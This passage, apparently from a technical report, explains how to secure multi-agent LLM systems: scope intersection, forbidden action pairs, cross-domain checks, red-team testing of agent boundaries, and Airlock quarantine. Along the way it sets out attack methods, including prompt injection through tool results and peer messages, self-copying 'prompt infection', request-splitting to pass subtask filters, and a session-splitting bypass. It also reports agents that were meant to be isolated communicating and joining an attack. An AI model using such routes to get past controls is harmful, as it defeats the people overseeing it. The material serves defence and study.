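An agent's scope S = (R, A, D, X) has four parts. R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions that it must not perform in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegating agent's scope with the limits of the receiving agent's role:

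S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When an orchestrator delegates a task to an agent, the agent's new scope keeps only the permissions that both the orchestrator and the agent's role have, and every prohibition from either. Suppose the orchestrator may read payroll and vendor records, and the finance role may read vendor records and bank statements and make payments. The finance agent can then only read vendor records. It cannot make payments because the orchestrator had no payment authority to delegate.

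Under this rule, an orchestrator's scope must include everything that any of its domain agents will need, so it has the widest access in the system. A company can reduce the danger by giving the orchestrator a separate scope for each task. A session for answering a leave request, for example, would not include access to payments.

#### Why the blast radius cannot grow

The scope also comes with a budget, which is the limit on a session's total use of valued resources described in the mapping section. Let Rᵢ be the resources in the scope of the i-th agent in a chain, cᵢ its budget ceiling and uᵢ the budget already used. If b(r) is the value of resource r, the agent can reach

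Bᵢ = {r in Rᵢ : b(r) ≤ cᵢ − uᵢ}.

Under the intersection rule, Rᵢ contains nothing outside Rᵢ₋₁. The ceiling cannot rise along the chain, and the receiving agent inherits the amount already used, so its remaining allowance, cᵢ − uᵢ, cannot exceed cᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁. Every resource in Bᵢ is therefore also in Bᵢ₋₁, so no agent can reach more than the one that delegated to it.

The proof fails if budgets are not cumulative. Suppose the orchestrator has used 0.7 of a budget of 1, which leaves 0.3. If the finance agent's usage starts from zero, it can reach a resource valued at 0.4 that the orchestrator no longer can. A compromised orchestrator could then get a new budget each time it delegated a step.

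The theorem covers only direct reach. A compromised finance agent may still use its replies to influence the orchestrator, which has a wider scope. The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every handoff, so the company has to choose roles and ceilings that reduce it.

#### Allowed actions, forbidden combinations

An HR agent has good reasons to read personnel files and to write to job applicants outside the company. If it does both in one session, it could send a personnel file to an outsider, even though each action is within its permissions. The enforcement point can prevent this by recording the types of action taken in the session and blocking forbidden combinations. If "read" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, an agent that has read a file can't send anything outside for the rest of that session, but it can still share the file with a colleague.

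Muruaga proves that this works if every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions in X. To complete a pair, the agent must request the second action after the first is on the list, and the enforcement point will refuse that request. The software has to check requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents acting at once could each perform half of a pair because neither action was on the list when the other was checked. X can also contain longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it into another document and then sending that document to someone inside the company.

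The proof depends on the list of pairs being complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair in one test, the success rate of data-theft attacks rose from zero to 39.9 percent.

Some jobs require a forbidden combination of actions. A support agent reads a customer's order and then writes to that customer, so it couldn't work under a ban on reading customer data and then sending messages outside. In Muruaga's system, a session's declared purpose can lift the ban on a particular pair of actions before the session begins. The ban then no longer protects that session, so the support agent needs other limits, such as access to only one customer's record.

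#### Test method and results

To test the enforcement point without depending on whether a model fell for an injection, Muruaga let the agent make its first legitimate tool call and then inserted the harmful call from AgentDojo's answer key. The age of the benchmark's attack wording therefore matters little here. Even without a defence, some inserted calls failed, for example because the agent had not yet retrieved the data the attacker wanted.

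He ran 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo this way. For InjecAgent, he checked whether the rules would allow the attacker's call after the actions already in the record.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | Exfiltration | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
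| InjecAgent | Data stealing | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Exfiltration means sending data or money out. The first row gives the range across the four AgentDojo domains. The zero mainly confirms that Muruaga's rules cover the benchmark's attacks, since the enforcement point always blocks a combination on its list.

Destruction and manipulation are harder to stop because they may take only one permitted action. Siu and colleagues note that an instruction to delete a file can be a legitimate cleanup or an attack, so a rule against all deletions would block both. Muruaga's system compares each action with the session's declared purpose, but this fails when the harmful action resembles the legitimate one. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, 12 created an unwanted calendar event during a task that already allowed the agent to write. The same weakness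 explains most of the direct harm in InjecAgent. The system does not check whether a payment's account number is correct, so it needs a payment tool that does.

The system also blocked some legitimate work. In 949 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. When a simulated person granted those approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. Under the strict setting, the drop was largest in banking, at 18.8 points, compared with 4.0 in travel. The checks took less than a millisecond on an otherwise idle laptop, but someone has to classify the tools and write the rules for each domain. In these tests, each domain's rules covered three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences.

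The guarantees depend on the attacker not having compromised the login service, the enforcement point, the signed policies, the approval service or the log. They also depend on every tool call going through the enforcement point, which an agent with a command shell and another route to the payment system could bypass. The system refuses all actions when the log is unavailable, which prevents unrecorded actions but means that a log outage stops every agent.

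Muruaga evaluated his own system, writing its rules for the benchmark domains, correcting faulty rules before the final runs and designing the adaptive attacks himself. The system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants and allowed one that split reading and sending between two sessions. In a matched comparison, Progent, which also restricts tool calls with software outside the model, also stopped every attack and let agents complete about as many tasks. The results therefore support enforcement outside the model more than they support his design over competing ones.

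### An ordered checklist

A company should build the boundaries in the following order, because each control is easier to bypass if the earlier ones are missing.

1. Give each domain agent its own identity and credentials. When an agent acts for a user, its authority should cover only that task and expire soon afterward. The cost is more accounts to manage, and some tasks will fail until someone finds out which permission is missing.

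2. Register only the tools that each agent needs, and keep tools that send, pay or delete away from agents that read strangers' text. The domain split itself had no measurable effect on completed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. Separating reader from actor adds at least one more model call to each task, and nobody measured its effect on useful work in the OpenClaw study. Stricter separation with CaMeL cost 13.4 points even with the strongest models, so the company should reserve it for agents that combine hostile input with serious powers.

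3. Restrict network exits to approved destinations, at the network level as well as in the tools, because a command shell can bypass the tools. The company has to maintain the list and check for approved services that forward requests, as in EchoLeak. Legitimate work will sometimes stop because a new supplier's site is not yet on the list.

4. Replace free text between agents with typed messages. An order number or an amount should have a fixed format, and any text from outside should travel as data that the receiving agent's planner doesn't read. Programmers have to define these formats for every handoff, and CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns. The separate data channel cost 3.2 points on average beyond CaMeL itself. Requests that nobody anticipated will need a person or a new message type.

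5. Require approval for irreversible actions. The approval should apply once, to the exact action and arguments that the person saw. Yu and colleagues add that software should check authorization again when a delayed action finally runs, because the circumstances may have changed. If 20 of the finance agent's 200 daily actions need approval and each takes two minutes, this costs 40 minutes of staff time a day. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests, so asking for approval too often can make each approval less reliable.

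## Finding harm that the boundaries do not stop

An enforcement point refuses calls that an agent has no permission to make. It does not stop harm done entirely through permitted calls, so a company has to search for that harm separately. The search can start inside one domain and then extend to the orchestrator, the messages between agents, the components they share, and outcomes that are harmful only in combination.

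### Harm inside one domain

A domain boundary cannot stop an attack that starts and ends in the same domain. For example, a finance agent can pay a false invoice using only finance tools, and an IT agent can reset the wrong person's password using only IT tools. To find these cases, the team identifies the most harmful call that the agent's permissions would allow for each tool that writes, pays or sends.

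A review should also cover the harm an agent can do by combining two tools. For example, a payment tool that takes bank accounts only from the vendor record offers little protection if the finance agent can also edit vendor records. An attacker can get the agent to change the account and then pay the invoice, and both calls pass their checks. Banning that combination within one session would not help if the agent makes the two calls in separate sessions. Companies have long given these two duties to different employees, and they can do the same with agents by not giving the agent that pays invoices the tool that edits vendor records.

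Reading can also cause harm within one domain. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) includes HR scenarios in which an agent is allowed to read each personnel field, but policy restricts the joined table. One scenario combines salary, performance and disciplinary data for each employee. Permissions that apply to one field at a time cannot express this restriction, but a reporting tool can enforce it by returning only approved combinations.

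### A compromised orchestrator

An attacker can compromise a language-model orchestrator through the text it reads. Ahad and colleagues cite two attacks that rely on hostile content inside the system. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) hijack the order in which agents act. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik and colleagues (2026) start from a compromised data source.

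A compromised orchestrator can do harm without any domain agent exceeding its permissions. It could ask the HR agent for a salary list, which that agent is allowed to provide for internal planning, and then give the list to the support agent as text for a customer reply. The customer would receive the salary list even though both agents had done only their normal work.

Spending limits can fail in a similar way. Suppose the payment system limits support's refunds, HR's expense claims and IT's purchases to 10,000 euros a day each. A compromised orchestrator could spend 30,000 euros a day without exceeding any of the three limits. Only a combined limit would stop it, and that limit would sometimes delay legitimate payments on busy days.

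Domain agents are unlikely to correct a bad plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The study concerned mistakes, but a hostile plan that looks sensible would probably get past later agents just as easily.

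Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that software check every privileged action against the agent's current authority, and never accept an upstream agent's request as proof of permission. In their example, a procurement agent has a limit of $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

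When the team reviews a domain agent, it should assume that every message from the orchestrator is hostile and work out what those messages could still make the agent do. If they could make the support agent send salary data to a customer, its email tool needs its own check on what it sends.

### Instructions in permitted messages

An attacker's instruction can travel from one agent to the next even when a company authenticates every agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a presentation at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a compliance agent that receives a tool result containing an instruction to approve all requests. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it to other agents without checking it again. A filter on incoming documents would not inspect the approval, because it comes from inside the system.

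The study tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Four of the attacks used messages between agents, and three spread through the orchestrator. Across all 14, the attack success rate was 31.2 percent without defences and 4.2 percent with four controls.

| Control | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
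| Cleaning text at every agent boundary | Indirect injection fell by 78% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | No privilege escalation paths remained |
| Anomaly detection on messages | Detected 84% of attempts to spread through the orchestrator |

The percentages are hard to apply elsewhere because Paul and Nandy do not report the models, the number of trials or the initial success rate of injection between agents. A 91 percent reduction would leave 4.5 percent if that rate was 50 percent, and 0.9 percent if it was 10 percent. They do give an initial rate of 43 percent for indirect injection through tool outputs, which cleaning the text would reduce to about 9.5 percent. They also report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85 percent of the time against defences that rely on a single mechanism, but not how such attackers fared against all four controls together.

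A signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the content is sound. The misled compliance agent would sign its false approval with a valid key. Signing stops an attacker from forging messages, and the record of origin can show that an approval followed from an untrusted tool result. In this case, the signature helps only if the receiving software acts on that record.

Models seem to trust other agents more than they should. Ahad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 82.4 percent of the models carried out explicitly harmful commands from a peer agent. This percentage does not measure how likely any one message is to succeed.

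Hostile text can also copy itself. In an attack that Lee and Tiwari named "prompt infection" in 2024, the hostile text instructs each agent that reads it to include it in its own messages. Reid and colleagues note that a compromised agent could reword the text before passing it on, and a filter that looks for known wording may then miss it. Defenders can also use rewording. If a separate program paraphrases every message, the instruction may not arrive intact.

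Typed messages do not fully solve this problem, because a false approval fits into a single yes-or-no field. Approval for consequential actions must still come from a source the attacker cannot influence.

### Components that several domains share

#### Memory and files

Reid and colleagues describe how a false belief spread through a shared file in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Claude Sonnet could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as evidence that the list was real.

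Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for a list that people repeatedly told them did not exist. Nobody had attacked the system, and the error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies. Shared files should therefore carry a record of who created them and from what evidence, and software should check that record before an agent acts on the contents.

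The same problem can arise where nobody intended agents to communicate. In July 2026, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and files in a shared space, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The map of influenced reach therefore has to include shared spaces not meant for communication.

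#### Credentials and quotas

A service account shared by HR and finance removes the boundary between them and makes it impossible to tell from the log which agent acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identity, linked to a named owner, because two copies of the same agent may behave differently.

Agents also compete for shared quotas. Suppose all four domain agents draw on one daily allowance of calls to a paid service. An attacker who floods support with tickets can use up the allowance, and finance then cannot process invoices for the rest of the day. No data has leaked and no record has changed, so a threat model that covers only confidentiality and integrity would omit this attack. A separate quota for each domain confines the outage to support.

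#### The base model

Most companies will probably run several domain agents on the same model, which makes the agents' mistakes similar. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two agents that run on one model should give the same wrong answer even more often, so a second agent's approval adds less assurance than a company might expect.

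An attack also spreads more easily when agents have similar weaknesses. Suppose a hostile ticket has a 0.5 percent chance of misleading the support agent, and the resulting text must then mislead the orchestrator and the finance agent. If each of those two steps independently has a 30 percent chance of success, one ticket reaches finance with probability 0.005 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00045. Over 200 tickets, the chance that at least one reaches finance is about 8.6 percent. But if all three agents run on the same model, wording that misleads one may also mislead the others. In the extreme case, every ticket that misleads support also misleads the other two, and the chance over 200 tickets rises to 63 percent, the same as for misleading support alone.

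The 30 percent figure is hypothetical, but the comparison shows why a company should not multiply the success rates of separate agents without testing the whole chain. Using a different model for finance may help, but it also gives the company another model to test and update.

### Violations that no single domain can detect

Agents can together break a company rule even when each agent's action is acceptable given the information in its own domain, because the relevant fact is in another domain. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls these context-fragmented violations. They involve no attacker, hostile text or faulty component.

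Their main example is Project Titan, a research project under a nondisclosure agreement. The research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email to customers about recent improvements. Bug fixes are usually good news, and marketing's records don't show that the name Titan is confidential.

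Giving marketing a list of secret project names would prevent this email, but it would also disclose the names to another department. The list would also stop working once an agent reworded the text. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" might become "resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "improved login security". A keyword filter would find nothing in the last version, even though the information still comes from the secret project.

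#### Why a local check cannot be reliable

Let Gᵢ be all the knowledge held in domain i. An action sequence is a context-fragmented violation if every action passes a check against the acting agent's own Gᵢ, but the whole sequence fails a check against the combined knowledge G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ.

Wu and Gong prove that no check limited to one domain's knowledge can reliably detect such a violation. Two companies' marketing departments could have identical records and receive identical messages, even though Titan is secret in the first company and public in the second. Marketing's check has the same input in both, so it must give the same answer. It will either miss the violation in the first company by allowing the email or stop legitimate work in the second by blocking it.

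This argument also applies to a more capable model, because the missing fact is not in its input. The argument does not rule out a cautious policy, such as sending every external email to a person for review, or a check that queries the other domain.

#### What eight models did

Wu and Gong built 200 workflows with 17 agents in seven domains to measure how often models go ahead anyway. In 160 workflows the requested action broke a company rule, and in the other 40 it was legitimate. Each agent's prompt described only the policies that would be known in its own domain. The table gives the share of the 160 violations that occurred, first with the models alone and then with a defence that checks across domains.

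| Model | Models alone | With the cross-domain check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

The agents did not know the rules in question, so the high rates do not mean that models knowingly broke them. A low rate may reflect general caution, and the study does not report how many of the 40 legitimate tasks each model refused. Developers have since released newer models.

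Violations were more common when data crossed between domains. Wu and Gong describe the best models' rate within a single domain as close to zero, but they don't publish separate figures for single-domain and cross-domain cases. Their breakdown by type of violation also doesn't match the overall rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the breakdown implies about 6 violations in 160 workflows, or 4 percent, but the table lists 13.8 percent. The study supports the claim that models often proceed without facts held elsewhere, but a company should not rely on the exact percentages or rankings.

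#### Signed labels and yes-or-no queries

The proposed defence, Distributed Sentinel, puts a small program beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. When the research agent sends its log entry, the program attaches a signed label that identifies the source record and its restrictions. The label follows the information through summaries and rewordings, and information combined from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them, as in FIDES.

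When the marketing agent tries to email customers, its program finds the label and checks with the research department's program whether the source record may go to an external audience. It may not, so marketing's program blocks the email. Marketing learns that it cannot send the text but not why, and research does not have to share its records.

This form of provenance tracking tends to block too much. The phrase "Improved login security" may be harmless enough to publish, but its label still prevents it from being shared externally. Someone with authority over the source must be able to release such text, or the restrictions will spread to more and more of the company's documents.

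Yes-or-no answers also leak information. Each reveals at most one bit, but 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and an answer about a particular record could help with membership inference. Wu and Gong acknowledge that repeated queries could reveal more than one query does, and suggest limiting their rate.

A small language model creates the labels by reading each agent's text and identifying the records it refers to. Its errors account for most of the violations that remain in the table. In a separate test of this step on 20 short examples, GPT-5 mini identified both the data and its recipient correctly in 15. The defence also assumes that no agent is compromised, so controls against injection are still needed.

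#### What an F1 of 0.95 means

Wu and Gong summarize their comparison with F1, which combines precision P, the share of blocked tasks that were real violations, with recall R, the share of violations blocked:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The last row is a hypothetical check that blocks every task.

| Check | Violations blocked, of 160 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 40 | F1 |
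|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | About 11 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 judging one action at a time | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Keyword rules | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Block everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |

Four-fifths of the test cases are violations, so mistakes on legitimate tasks have little effect on F1. A check that blocked all work would score higher than the prompt-based filter. Distributed Sentinel blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate tasks.

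In ordinary work, violations would be much rarer. If 10 of 1,000 actions were violations, a system with the same error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also block about 270 legitimate actions. The real number should be lower, because Wu and Gong designed the legitimate cases to resemble violations. In their survey, 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers estimated that the system would block under 2 percent of legitimate operations. Even at 2 percent, it would block about 20 legitimate actions for every 10 violations. A company would have to measure how often the system blocks legitimate actions in its own workflows before letting it block anything automatically.

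Distributed Sentinel matched the benchmark on about 92 percent of cases, compared with 98.5 percent for a central checker with full access to every domain's data labels and sharing rules. Wu and Gong built the central checker to validate their benchmark, so its rules may fit the cases unusually well. Still, the argument for the distributed version is more about privacy between departments than accuracy.

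#### Where the completeness claim fails

Wu and Gong also claim that their system detects every violation that a central checker with all domains' knowledge would detect. The proof assumes that at least one domain holds the violated constraint and concludes that this domain's check will block the action. This reasoning works for Titan because the research domain holds both the fact that the project is secret and the rule against disclosing it.

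It does not work if the violation depends on facts from two domains. Suppose HR tells managers that someone on an eight-person team is on medical leave, without naming the person. IT gives managers a list of suspended accounts with names and dates. Managers are allowed to see each document. If a planning agent puts both into one report, the team's only suspended account identifies the person on leave.

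Under the proposed protocol, the planning agent's program queries HR and IT on whether each department's record may go to managers. Both answers are yes, so the program allows the report. Writing the rule into HR's records would not help, because HR's check would also need IT's list to detect that the report breaks the rule.

The benchmark includes violations of this kind. Distributed Sentinel caught 19 of 20 cases in which harmless fields added up to a sensitive conclusion, and 19 of 20 in which fragments added up to a secret. But the published prototype code checks the whole workflow against a list of dangerous combinations, such as salary with personal data. This check may explain these results, and the completeness proof does not cover it. It can catch only the combinations that someone thought to list, and Wu and Gong leave the general problem of identifying people from combined data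 to future work.

A company can reduce the gap by checking all of a report's sources together. One service would receive the report's destination and the labels of every source, and compare them with a list of forbidden combinations. The service would hold some information about every domain's secrets, so the company would have to protect it at least as well as the most sensitive domain.

### One request, several acceptable steps

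In a context-fragmented violation, the missing fact is in another department. A related failure, which Ahad and colleagues call semantic intent fragmentation, can occur even when the policy is known, because reviewers check each subtask but nobody checks the whole plan. An employee with ordinary access makes one routine-sounding request, and the orchestrator splits it into subtasks that each pass review but together break company policy. The employee does not need to plant any text or send a second message.

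In one of their scenarios, an employee asks for a continuous feed of customer account data to a cloud dashboard so that board members can see it on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, convert them to the dashboard's format, and publish them with automatic updates. Each task is normal on its own, but together they send customers' personal data to an outside workspace without the required approval.

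#### Design and results

The study used 14 such requests in finance, information security and HR. A language model wrote them from a description of each scenario, with instructions to make them sound legitimate and avoid 16 suspicious words. The orchestrator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, divided each request into three subtasks. The researchers then compared checks on the subtasks with checks on the whole plan, and ran the same checks on eight harmless requests.

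| Check | Flagged for the 14 attack requests | Flagged for the 8 harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard and KoalaAI, on subtasks | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 |
| WildGuard, on subtasks | 16 of 42 | 7 of 24 |
| Prompt Guard, on plans | 11 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Data-flow rules, on plans | 12 of 14 | 0 of 8 |
| Language-model judge, on plans | 10 of 14 | 0 of 8 |

The attack succeeded for 10 of the 14 requests (71 percent) by the study's criteria. The rate was 44 percent for requests the researchers wrote themselves.

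The failure of the subtask checks is not very surprising, because Llama Guard and KoalaAI's classifier screen for dangerous or offensive content, and publishing a dashboard is neither. When a language model was instead used to check whether any single step exceeded its authorized scope, it flagged all 14 plans. Ahad and colleagues report no such test on harmless plans, so it may flag those too. Still, the result is evidence against their claim that no better check on individual subtasks could close the gap. In one of the ten successful cases, which linked protected characteristics such as disability to managers' identifiers, they themselves describe the violation as visible in a single subtask.

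They also prove that a plan evades every classifier with threshold τ exactly when its "fragmentation score" is above 1 − τ. This score is 1 minus the highest score that any classifier gives to any subtask. The theorem therefore restates the definition that a plan gets through if no subtask scores high enough for a classifier to block it. It does not establish how a classifier given the company's policy would score the subtasks.

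The claim that stronger orchestrators are more vulnerable also rests on little evidence. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as orchestrator, the attack succeeded for 5 of the 14 requests, but that model produced a usable plan for only 9. The success rate among usable plans was therefore 56 percent, compared with 71 percent for the larger model. With so few plans, the difference could easily be due to chance.

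#### Checking the plan before it runs

The defence examines the complete plan before any agent starts work. Fixed rules check for data leaving the company, retrieval of more data than the task needs, automatic changes without approval, and combinations of fields that identify people. Then a language-model judge, Mistral 7B, checks for a specific policy clause that the plan as a whole would violate.

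Ahad and colleagues report that the fixed rules and the judge together detected all ten successful attacks, with no false alarms. The judge was certain to detect all ten, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge had called the plan unsafe. The fixed rules alone flagged nine of the ten, which is better evidence because they played no part in deciding which attacks succeeded. They missed a plan that shared data through a dashboard link with a built-in access token, which their keywords did not cover. The test included only eight harmless requests, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

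The defence also needs human reviewers. It would reject a plan automatically only if the judge's confidence were above 85 percent, which was true for four of the ten attacks. The other six would go to a reviewer.

No one has tested whether a company needs this check in addition to provenance tracking. Ahad and colleagues argue that FIDES and CaMeL act too late because they check calls while the plan is running. But in the dashboard example, the publishing step would carry the labels of the customer records, so a policy that limited those records to employees should block it at that point. The researchers ran neither system, and they simulated the agents with prompts instead of using a working installation. Checking the plan first would still avoid running the earlier steps unnecessarily and let a reviewer see the whole purpose of the request at once.

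A plan check also requires a complete plan, which an orchestrator never produces if it chooses each subtask after reading the result of the previous one. For such a system, the software would have to log the data retrieved so far and repeat the check before every step that sends something out or changes a record.

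## Testing the partition and containing a breach

The map of reach predicts what an attacker could do with each agent. A company tests those predictions by giving a tester control of an agent and checking whether they can get further than the map predicts. Testing will miss some faults, so the company also has to decide in advance what it will stop when one shows up in use.

### Assume that each agent is compromised

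The tester chooses the agent's calls directly, as in Muruaga's tests of Bounded Agents, and doesn't have to trick a model into making them. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well one model resists one attack. The tester should work from inside the agent's process, with its credentials, files and network connection, so that the test covers all of the agent's effective capabilities. The company runs the test on a copy of the system with invented records, where the tools log payments and emails instead of sending them. A few records in each store carry unique markers for spotting leaks, as in *EAIR*.

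The tester tries all 96 combinations of the invented company's four agents and 24 tools. With no links between the domains, 24 should work and 72 should fail. Where a call works, the tester also tries arguments outside the agent's job, such as another customer's record or an amount just above a limit. The tester then looks for ways around the tools, including stored passwords and direct connections to another domain's database.

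If a call succeeds even though the map rules it out, either a control is missing or the map is wrong. When an allowed call fails, the company should find out why before removing anything from the map, because an expired test password can cause the same failure as a working control.

The next round tests influenced reach. The tester still controls only one agent, but uses that agent's messages, memory and shared files to steer the others. The company should run this round in two ways. In the first, the tester also chooses the receiving agent's calls, as if that agent obeyed every instruction. This shows the limits set by software, which hold whichever model the company uses. In the second, the receiving agent's own model decides what to do, and the company measures how often it complies. That rate may change with the next model update. The tester should also start a new session to check whether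 anything planted in memory comes back.

In a test with a compromised orchestrator, the tester writes every task assignment and reads every reply. Each domain's limits should still hold, and so should any limit that covers several domains, such as a daily spending total.

Finally, the tester controls two agents at once. The four domain agents and the orchestrator form ten pairs. On the map, a pair's reach is simply the two agents' reach added together:

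I(a, b) = I(a) ∪ I(b).

A correct map of each agent's tools already contains every tool that an attacker controlling two agents can use, but the pair may achieve outcomes that neither agent could alone. For example, denying the finance agent access to vendor records does not help if the attacker also controls the agent that edits them. Similarly, an HR agent that can read salaries and a support agent that can write to customers could together leak the salaries if the HR agent can pass them to the support agent. The tester should look for places where this could happen, such as a shared calendar or a ticket's comment field.

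A system of 200 agents has 19,900 pairs, too many to test by hand. The company can start with pairs in which one agent reads sensitive data and the other sends messages outside the company, and pairs whose duties the company has deliberately separated.

FINOS recommends testing isolation controls regularly and running penetration tests aimed specifically at the boundaries between agents.

### What a clean result proves

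When fixed software decides whether to allow a call, repeating the same call 600 times adds almost no information. Trying every route and every kind of argument is more useful, because a single wrong decision reveals a fault.

When a model decides, results vary and the number of trials matters. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

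(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The combined defence in the OpenClaw study stopped all 649 attack emails, which gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3 ÷ 649, or 0.46 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

The bound covers only attacks drawn from the same pool. Those 649 emails came from one contest and had already succeeded against a single agent, so the result does not limit the success rate of poisoned tools or false invoices. The bound also requires the trials to be independent. If the 649 emails were variations on 50 ideas, and all versions of an idea worked or failed together, the test would amount to 50 trials and the bound would be 6 percent.

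Adaptive attackers search for whatever works, so their attempts are not a random sample from any pool. A defence that fails against one email in 10,000 has about a 94 percent chance of passing a test with 649 randomly chosen emails, but an attacker who finds an email that works can keep sending it. A company should therefore report adaptive testing separately, with the testers' skills, their access and the time they spent. If the testers search for ten days without success, the company cannot calculate a probability of attack from that result.

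### Tracing a fault with Airlock

When a fault gets past the boundaries, stopping the agent that caused it may not be enough, because other agents may have read its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to stop only the work the fault has reached.

Airlock narrows permissions down a tree of tasks by the same intersection rule as Bounded Agents. Data doesn't follow the tree, though. HR and finance agents with no authority over each other may still read the same file. Airlock therefore also keeps a provenance graph, a record of which task read which data and when. A task or piece of data v is tainted if

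v is in X₀, or v used some tainted u at or after the time u became tainted.

Here X₀ is the set of original sources of the fault. An agent that read a file before the fault corrupted it is not tainted, but one that read it afterward is.

When an alert arrives, Airlock follows the graph forward from the source. Its default response, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task and holds back its output. The alternative, called an optimized cut, looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates tainted work from the actions the operator wants to protect. It might leave an assistant running but remove its permission to operate a device. It counts a restriction only if it can take effect in time, which under the default settings means

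current time + 0.05 s + 0.4 s < earliest time of the harmful action.

The 0.05 seconds are for planning, and the 0.4 seconds are for the command to reach the machine and take effect. Because these are estimates, Airlock waits until every machine involved has confirmed its restrictions before it releases any temporary hold. In the main tests this took a median of 0.18 seconds. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted task can complete a protected action once all these machines have confirmed, but one may do so between the alert and that confirmation.

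#### A bad schedule in a smart home

In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home service, a planner supplies a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and operates a desk lamp on request. Its shared memory carries information between conversations. A separate automation agent controls two other devices without reading the schedule. In the test, one schedule entry is wrong.

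A late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, in the median run, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted and 7 bad lamp commands had run. Another 13 bad commands could still be prevented, and the first was due to run 7.6 seconds later. Agents had issued almost none of these yet, so the operator had to stop work that had not started, and clearing a queue of pending commands would not have helped.

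The table compares the possible responses to that alert. The last two columns come from 54 further runs of office-style workflows with seven agents on three sites. "Clean" means no tainted task completed a protected action after the alert, and "work kept" is the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone.

| Response | Bad lamp commands after the alert | Automation commands kept, of 10 | Clean workflow runs, of 54 | Work kept |
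|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Block the faulty output | 13 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 11 | 10 | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 10 | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected outputs | 0 | 0 | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 10 | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 10 | 54 | 100% |

Blocking the source did not protect the lamp because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong. Stopping the team worked in the smart home, where the damage stayed within one team, but failed in most of the workflow runs because agents in other teams had read the bad data.

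The smart-home figures alone only weakly support selective isolation. After the late alert, full quarantine had the same results as stopping the team, because both shut the assistant down. The optimized cut kept the assistant running, but all of its roughly 33 remaining answers relied on the bad schedule and none was correct.

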